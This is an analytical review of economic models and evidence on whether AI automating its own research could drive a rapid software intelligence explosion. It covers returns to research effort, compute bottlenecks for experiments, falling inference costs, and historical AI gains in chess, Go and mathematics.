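Even if a limited supply of chips slows the training of larger models, the same chips can run a great many copies of a finished one. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is 20 million researcher-equivalents at OpenAI alone, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models. If it needed 30 times as much compute for reasoning per day of work, the central estimate would fall to about 670,000. At 1,000 times as much, it would fall to 20,000, still several times the number of researchers at a leading company, but the low end of the range would be only 2,000, which would give no advantage in numbers. The calculation also assigns all of OpenAI's inference compute to research, although paying customers use it. A tenth of that compute would run 2 million researcher-equivalents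 on the central estimate, so a company could get most of the benefit while still serving its customers.

Duplicated work and waiting for experiments would limit how much the copies could achieve, but not how many there could be. The estimated number of copies would have to be thousands of times too high before hardware prevented a company from running more AI researchers than it has human ones.

### The falling price of a given ability

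The number of copies would probably rise quickly even on the same chips, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill at different dates, and found that it fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question.

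The price of achieving a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. An AI system that can do research might therefore be too expensive to use widely at first, but not for long. If it cost 1,000 times too much, a 13-fold annual fall would close the gap in 2.7 years, and the initial 75-fold rate, if it lasted, would close it in about 19 months. Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in price, since their performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year.

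Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites prices falling by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2 on another. Prices also differ from costs. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price only reduces profit and would not let a developer run more copies. One reader pointed out that AI companies have been making losses, so investors may be paying for part of the decline. Another doubted that open-ended work is getting cheaper nearly as fast as benchmark questions, because it also involves failed attempts, checking and human approval. This objection is serious for AI research, where somebody has to test whether an idea works.

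The falling price applies to abilities that some model already has. A lower price can let a developer run many expert-level AI researchers instead of a few, but it does not by itself produce a better one.

The limits on money and construction clearly slow only the first of the three routes past human level, larger training runs. At the present rate, these can grow by about a factor of two in six months, and considerably less if investors lose patience. Running many copies requires no construction, since the chips are in place before the first expert-level model has finished training. Better training methods need no new factories either, though Nesov may be right that they run out when compute stops growing. A takeoff that lasted only months would have to run almost entirely on hardware that existed when it began, and the copies would have to find better methods fast enough to make up for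 the lack of new chips.

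## Models of AI improving itself on fixed hardware

Most calculations of a software intelligence explosion adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth across a whole economy. In that model, growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises and how fast new ideas become harder to find.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the model as

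dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the training compute, A has doubled. dA/dt is how fast A rises, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes the same staff twice as long as the one before.

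Once AI does all the research, better software increases the number of researchers, unlike better products in most industries. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it rises over time if λ is larger than β.

Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r is λ divided by β and measures the *returns to research effort*. When r is 1, software doubles at regular intervals. When r is below 1, AI still improves itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so full automation alone does not guarantee the explosion that Good expected.

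The assumption that E is proportional to A is safest when better software lets each copy of the model run on less compute. Better training instead produces a more capable model, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they admit is questionable.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's (2025) estimates for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Each time software quality doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^1.40, or 2.64. Ideas also get harder to find, which divides the speed by 2^1.01, or 2.01. Overall, progress speeds up 1.31-fold, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months,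 roughly the recent pace.

The table compares this case with one where r is exactly 1 and one where λ is 0.2 less than β, which makes each doubling take about 15 percent longer than the last.

| | λ − β = 0.39 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
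| All nine doublings | 17 months | 41 months | 75 months |
| Pace afterwards, compared with the start | 11 times as fast | The same | 0.3 times as fast |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times better in every case. They take less than a year and a half in the first column and more than six years in the last, although the exponents differ by only about 0.6.

In the first column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 19 months. Software cannot become infinitely good, so the equation must fail before then. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

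The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on the size of the two exponents. Halving both leaves r at 1.39 but lengthens the time to a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to 32. This makes the timing hard to estimate, because the data constrain the ratio much more tightly than either exponent. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 for research effort unrealistic, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the speed of progress. They hope the ratio is still roughly right.

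### Estimates of r from past research

To estimate r, Ho and Whitfill compared the growth in research effort with the resulting rate of software improvement. They measured effort by the number of papers published each year and took the rate of improvement from earlier studies. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) both extend well below 1.

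They also measured effort by OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of employees between 2022 and 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Compute made up roughly two thirds of research costs, so the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. When progress is steady, r is the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research input, which here is about 0.96. For language models, this measure of effort implies a slight slowdown, while the other implies a rapid acceleration.

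Both measures miss research done elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision, and OpenAI draws on academic research. Research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so including academic research would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including those would raise r further.

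Other errors make the estimates too high. If some of the improvements depended on growing compute, the same effort would achieve less on fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant. They propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, because collecting more papers would not fix these problems.

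### Simulations with a sudden start

The 17-month example begins at today's pace of progress, with no jump when AI takes over research from people. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, includes such a jump. Its simulations start when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on.

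Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The value of r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls to zero as software approaches a ceiling. The ceiling is 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting level, a range the report describes as partly guesswork.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
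|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. Since the simulations add no compute, three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

Much of this result comes from the initial jump. If the jump is eightfold and r is exactly 1, progress doesn't accelerate any further, but a year still brings eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. If each doubling took 15 percent longer than the last, the same jump would bring only about a year and a half of overall progress in the first year.

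The evidence for the size of the jump is thin and rests on researchers' informed guesses about a situation nobody has experienced. Five AI researchers gave estimates between 2-fold and 20-fold for how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress overall. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, considered the reverse case and thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow them by 40 percent.

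Three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. If AI as good as the best human researchers improved that much again, it would probably be clearly better than experts in many fields, so the simulations support a takeoff of less than a year. But the simulations track effective compute rather than particular abilities, so they cannot show whether the gains would extend to work where answers are hard to check. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI.

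### Cheaper copies and a shrinking human share

Tadepalli's model does not assume that AI has taken over all research. It requires improvements in both work per chip and the share of tasks AI can do, and the returns to each must exceed 1.

*Efficiency returns* measure how fast output per chip, on tasks AI can already do, has grown relative to research effort. Tadepalli estimates that this output has grown 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold, which makes efficiency returns 1.07.

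*Capability returns* measure whether AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that people still do. Tadepalli then removes the part of the trend due to growing compute and gets capability returns of 3.45.

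Both central estimates exceed 1 but are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws, and efficiency's growth rate accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

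Published estimates of that rate range from 9 percent a year, which would put the efficiency returns at only 0.1, to 3.2-fold a year, which would put them at about 1.4. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that help small and large training runs equally. If most other improvements stop when runs stop growing, as Nesov expects, the lowest estimate is the relevant one and there is no explosion.

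Tadepalli's capability estimate also depends on how well METR's tests represent research. People may still do work such as choosing which projects to pursue long after AI can complete month-long programming tasks. But the model may understate what AI with better judgement than any human researcher could discover, because it treats such AI only as more efficient labour.

### How strong the loop is now

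*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the self-improvement loop as it works today. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling the efficiency of training methods adds about 4.5 ECI points. They also assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. To keep the loop going without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must therefore double research productivity, which takes a gain of at least 15 percent per point. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate a gain of about 9 percent per point, which makes research only about 1.5 times as productive. The loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs, and it appears to be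 getting stronger.

The threshold depends on an uncertain assumption about research returns. Estimates of yearly progress in training methods range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. With inputs still tripling, the threshold would be about 40 percent at the low end of that range and about 7 percent at the high end, which the present loop would already exceed. Research inputs may also be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress has not sped up to match, the returns are lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the same researchers describe the calibration as very loose but do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

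An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, the whole run would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes *growth spurts* and think them likely, because AI will help more with some parts of training than with others.

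They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other economically valuable work. This would be an intelligence explosion in AI research without a full takeoff. It is a realistic possibility because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has improved other abilities unevenly.

Ramez Naam, a science fiction author who also writes about technology, thinks the loop is much weaker. He argued in September 2026 that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects superhuman AI in fields where computers can check the answers, but he doubts that such AI would make each further improvement arrive sooner.

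One of his figures comes from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments were a good measure of research output, doubling the output would take more than 1,000 times as many tokens, a return far too small for an explosion. But the number of experiments depends on the available chips as well as AI labour, and researchers may use extra tokens to choose better experiments rather than run more of them. The comparison is good evidence that progress is much smaller than the growth in token use would suggest, but weaker evidence about how much the additional AI labour achieved.

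### Limits on working in parallel

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam objects to the high value of λ behind the 17-month example, in which Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments Naam reviews with large teams of AI agents, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds at most as much as the previous one, and often less. If research worked like this, going from one million copies to two million would speed it up by only about 5 percent, and no plausible rate of software improvement would make up the difference.

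Replacing λ with a lower constant would be a weaker objection, because the historical data mainly determine the ratio of the exponents. A lower λ therefore implies a lower β, and r stays about the same. Naam's argument is much stronger if returns shrink as the workforce grows, because λ would then fall during the explosion while ideas kept getting harder to find. Copies of one model may also duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do.

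However, a team of agents attacking one problem is an imperfect model of a research programme, because a programme can divide its workers among thousands of questions. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam rightly points out that we cannot tell from the size of the team what the last 9,000 agents contributed.

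The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which extra researchers can raise the speed of progress only up to a maximum set by the current software. Near that maximum, the software has to improve before a larger workforce can speed up progress much further. In the standard model, by contrast, enough extra researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Trammell's equation is more realistic, since some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time to finish, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder to fit to data.

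The time needed for each round of improvement also limits growth. In the 17-month example, the twentieth doubling would take less than a day, although a large training run now takes months. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that growth cannot head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time per round, called the *generation time*, rapidly approaches zero.

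Ord's result rules out a literal singularity under realistic delays, but growth can still be extremely fast. If every generation took a month but multiplied software quality by 2, then 4, then 8, growth would be faster than exponential but finite on every date. A takeoff requires only that the first few rounds be quick. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version of their simulations in which developers use part of each software gain to shorten training, and their main conclusion held.

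### Rising research costs and the role of compute

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas use research spending to argue against an intelligence explosion, as Noah Smith summarises in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Garicano and Imas also estimate a model of AI improving itself and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

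The optimistic calculations already include rising difficulty, which weakens this objection. With β at 1.01, as in the 17-month example, a fixed staff needs about twice as long for each doubling as for the one before. Progress still accelerates because the workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Rising costs would prevent an explosion only if they rose faster than automated research labour became cheaper and better. Spending figures alone can't show whether that would happen, because they cover a period when developers had to pay people and buy chips to expand research.

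The same difference partly explains why Naam's conclusions differ from Davidson and Houlden's. Naam measures a loop in which people still do much of the work, whereas Davidson and Houlden's simulations begin after AI has replaced all of them. If people do half the work on a project, even infinitely fast AI can at most double its speed, and if they do a hundredth, the limit is a hundredfold. The loop could therefore be weak today and become much stronger as AI takes over the last human tasks. Naam replies that full automation would not remove the diminishing returns, so the dispute again depends on r.

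The largest remaining difference is how the models treat compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues leave it out of the 17-month example. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r could be a third of their original estimates if this compute stays fixed and labour can only partly replace it. Even the 1.89 for language models would then fall to 0.63. Davidson and Houlden also allow for scarce compute, but they adjust for AI becoming smarter, and their median r is still 1.2.

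## Whether compute for experiments would hold back automated research

Researchers have to test a new training method to know whether it works, and testing requires computing power. Suppose a developer with a data centre the size of Colossus 2 spends three months running only tests, each a thousandth as large as the run that produced Grok 4. It could complete about 10,000 tests. That is enough for 5,000 human researchers to run two each, but 20 million automated researchers would get only one test for every 2,000 of them. Past some point, adding researchers would only make them wait longer to run their tests.

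In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls limited compute for experiments one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, though he doubts it would prevent one. A second part of the objection is that even if automated researchers used the chips perfectly, each new idea would take more experiments to find than the last, so progress on fixed hardware would eventually slow.

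### How fixed chips could cap the speed of research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it is:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, each measured as a multiple of today's level. The weight a sets how much compute matters at present. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is 1 or more, enough labour can raise the speed without limit, but if σ is below 1, the speed has a maximum no matter how many researchers there are or how fast they think.

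Davidson gives labour and compute a weight of one half each. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and with today's compute the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). However large L becomes, the speed at most doubles, just as it would if AI could do only half the work on a project. If σ is about 0.83, then ρ is −0.2. L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the speed approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's.

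| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Davidson concludes that with σ between 0.83 and 1, a shortage of compute would matter little until late in an explosion. This conclusion depends on how suddenly the labour arrives. Replacing 5,000 people with 20 million equally able copies would increase labour 4,000-fold on the first day. Progress would then be 63 times as fast if σ were 1, but only 13 times as fast if σ were 0.83. A 13-fold speedup would still be enough for a fast takeoff, at least while it lasted, but a twofold speedup probably would not be.

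The maximum speed, a^(1/ρ), also depends on the weight a, which equals compute's present share of research costs if companies spend efficiently. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two thirds, which lowers the maximum from 32 to 7.6 when σ is 0.83, and from 2 to 1.5 when σ is 0.5. But companies may be unable to hire as many excellent researchers as they would like at any reasonable salary. Labour's weight would then be larger than its share of costs, and the maximum would be higher.

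Economists have estimated σ for labour and physical capital in other industries. One study of American manufacturing found 0.7, and Davidson reports a range of about 0.45 to 0.87. These estimates are weak evidence about AI research, because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of trying an idea on a small model first, and because they usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a plentiful input, which automated researchers might do in days.

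### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that a company does its research as cheaply as it can. It then follows, with one symbol changed, that

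ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company with σ at 0.5 buys 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and one with σ at 2.58 buys six times as much. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and compute per employee rose by an even larger factor. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was therefore high, at 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

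However, experiments may have to grow along with the models. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Such experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than chips became cheaper. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

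In the first case, whether progress accelerates depends on r, the returns to research effort, as in the previous section. In the second case, an explosion on fixed hardware would happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

Both estimates rest on very little data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

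Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. Experiments would then have used nine times as much compute as training, rather than a third as much. Getting this ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

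Adding training compute to the model lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. This is a reason to distrust the higher estimate, because the addition should have made no difference if the first version of the model were right. It doesn't show that the second version is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

### Improvements that pay off at large scale

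The two versions differ on whether useful experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. One way to investigate this is to examine where past improvements came from and how they performed at small scale.

An earlier study estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed for the same performance. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate reductions. The total stayed below 100 even when they included published estimates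 for improvements they could not test.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main earlier design for language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. They extrapolated that its advantage would be 352-fold in the training runs of 2023. Correcting the balance between model size and data multiplied the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the corrected balance account for 88 percent of that total.

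The extrapolation is very long. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 runs in the calculation used about 10²². Gundlach and colleagues also did not test data quality or any method introduced after 2023. But they may have understated the role of scale, because they treated *mixture-of-experts*, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies in which this gain is 7-fold or even 20-fold in large runs and keeps growing.

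If the result holds up, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from a few old ones becoming more valuable, which supports Nesov's view that better methods largely depend on growing compute. Forethought estimates the size of this dependence using an earlier version of the paper, which had larger totals. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, with almost all of that gain coming from the transformer. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at a fixed model size and amount of data to be around 1.6-fold a year. Using that rate instead of threefold would cut Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to about 0.8.

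Past progress may be a poor guide, though. Davidson lowers his estimate of r because researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale of hardware, and fixed hardware opens up no new scale. But Forethought says the scale at which an explosion begins might offer many methods that nobody could have found in smaller runs. Nobody has data on how many ideas remain to be found at a scale that developers have only just reached.

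The other implication is that researchers who can run only small tests may miss the best ideas or adopt bad ones. The historical evidence is mixed. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a summary of a November 2026 discussion between Davidson and James Tillman, gives the transformer as an example of a breakthrough that shows its benefit only at large scale. That is too strong. An eightfold saving in a tiny model is hard to overlook, so a researcher limited to small runs would have adopted the transformer without knowing how valuable it would become.

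The balance between model size and data is a better example for the sceptics. Researchers at first recommended too little data, partly because they had studied small models. According to Forethought, the correct rule brings almost no benefit at 10²⁰ operations. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs and harmed large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

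### Ways to need fewer large experiments

Davidson expects σ to be higher in AI research than in manufacturing, most likely between 0.83 and 1, because researchers can find ways to manage with fewer large experiments. He thinks a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible, given how much abundant labour could do. He formed this judgement partly in conversations with AI researchers, and it has not been tested.

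More capable researchers choose better experiments and stop failing ones sooner. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI systems can already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. But if one test in ten succeeds today, even perfect choice can produce at most ten times as many successes from the same chips.

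Researchers could also learn more from small runs. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the relevant quantity is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a number x for how far researchers can extrapolate. If a run a thousandth of the frontier size is informative enough, x is 1,000. AI that could learn as much from runs a tenth as large would in effect have ten times as many chips. Scaling laws show that extrapolating from small runs works for some questions, such as how the loss falls as a model grows. But the mistaken rule about model size and data was also extrapolated from small runs, so the method can fail on important questions.

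When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same compute. If running models also becomes twice as efficient, the number of automated researchers doubles too. Research output then doubles whatever σ is, because both inputs have doubled, and the condition for acceleration goes back to r > 1. In theory this is the best of Davidson's replies, because the objection depends on one of the inputs being fixed.

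More efficient methods do not relieve a shortage of compute if the useful experiments are the ones near the frontier. Chan and colleagues note that better methods make experiments and training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so a developer who always trains the best model its chips allow can run no more full-sized tests than before. Davidson replies that software progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew much faster than the supply of chips. The results of Gundlach and colleagues weaken this reply considerably. If measured progress came mostly from scaling up old inventions, it could have stayed steady even while a shortage of large experiments slowed the discovery of new ones.

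Finally, some improvements need no large training run. Developers can give a model better tools, improve the training it gets after pretraining, or build better training environments. Epoch AI thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress came from better data, which would explain why models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. It also lists estimates that a single improvement after pretraining usually helps as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute. Reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, but a developer that already has a large model can test such methods on it without pretraining another.

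Looking for improvements that take little compute to test seems the most promising way around the shortage, and reinforcement learning has already shown that this can bring large gains, but it may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, as when it makes finished models run more efficiently, and less with new network designs. Some of these improvements can only bring limited gains, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. More efficient models also let a company run more automated researchers, but the problem was that those researchers didn't have enough compute for their experiments.

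Davidson and Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, lean in opposite directions, but their estimates are close. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about 15 percent for software progress of that size. At the normal rate of threefold a year, such a gain would take more than ten years. A takeoff could be fast with a much smaller gain, so reasons to doubt an explosion on that scale are weaker reasons to doubt a fast takeoff.

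### How to find the value of σ

A company could test this most directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing how much each team improved a model. Some teams would need to get more of both, to distinguish the effect of a chip shortage from that of large teams duplicating work. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in place of people or, cheaper still, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

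The survey would provide some information about the weights but very little about σ. With equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, 40 percent if it is 0.83 and 47 percent if it is 2.58, and no manager could tell these increases apart. With a hundred times the labour, output rises 2-fold, 6-fold or 35-fold respectively, so even a rough experiment could distinguish the three values. A company can run such an experiment by giving some teams a hundred times as many AI agents without changing their budgets for experiments, which it could not do with human staff.

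The teams' best ideas would then have to be tested in a large run, because otherwise the trial would show only how well AI agents improve small models. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that testing at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, and very few organisations have that much.

Company accounts could offer a cheaper way to estimate σ. As AI labour gets cheaper relative to experiments, the share of research spending that goes to experiments should rise if σ is below 1 and fall if it is above 1. Measuring this requires several years of figures on a company's spending on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. OpenAI has reported a very large increase in the share of its research compute that runs coding models, but not the starting level or the cost of its staff, which are also needed to estimate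 σ. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish such figures, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring them.

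## Measured capability gains and predicted plateaus

### Passing people in chess, Go and mathematics

Chess has the longest record of AI approaching the best people and then passing them. In 1957 a program probably played at a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any person's rating up to 2020, and by 2020 the best program had reached 3,558. Programs gained about 43 points a year before they passed people and 47 a year afterwards. The 1957 figure comes from a chart without sources, and averages over many years can miss a brief jump, but these ratings show no sign of a lasting slowdown at human level.

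Chess programs took 49 years to cross the whole human range. Their takeoff was very slow even when measured from expert level, where a takeoff starts. At 43 rating points a year, it takes about 20 years to go from a professional's rating of about 2,200 to 200 points above the best human.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) finds that more than 30 years passed between Go programs that could beat beginners, some time before 1987, and a program that beat the top-ranked player in 2017. But the part of the range that matters for a takeoff took about 15 months, from AlphaGo's first win against a professional in October 2015 to AlphaGo Master's 60 online wins against top professionals around the start of 2017.

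Language models have improved quickly at mathematics too. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) tested models on problems from American school competitions. The best model solved 7 percent of them, while a PhD student who did not especially like mathematics solved about 40 percent and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90 percent.

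| Date | Result in mathematics |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The best language model solves 7 percent of a set of school competition problems |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems solve four of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal |
| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solve five of the six, enough for gold |
| July 2026 | Systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu get full marks, as 7 of the 666 human contestants do |
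| November 2026 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way, so AI did not do the work alone. Still, the proof came only 28 months after AI won a silver medal in a contest for school students, and mathematicians had been unable to prove the conjecture for 167 years.

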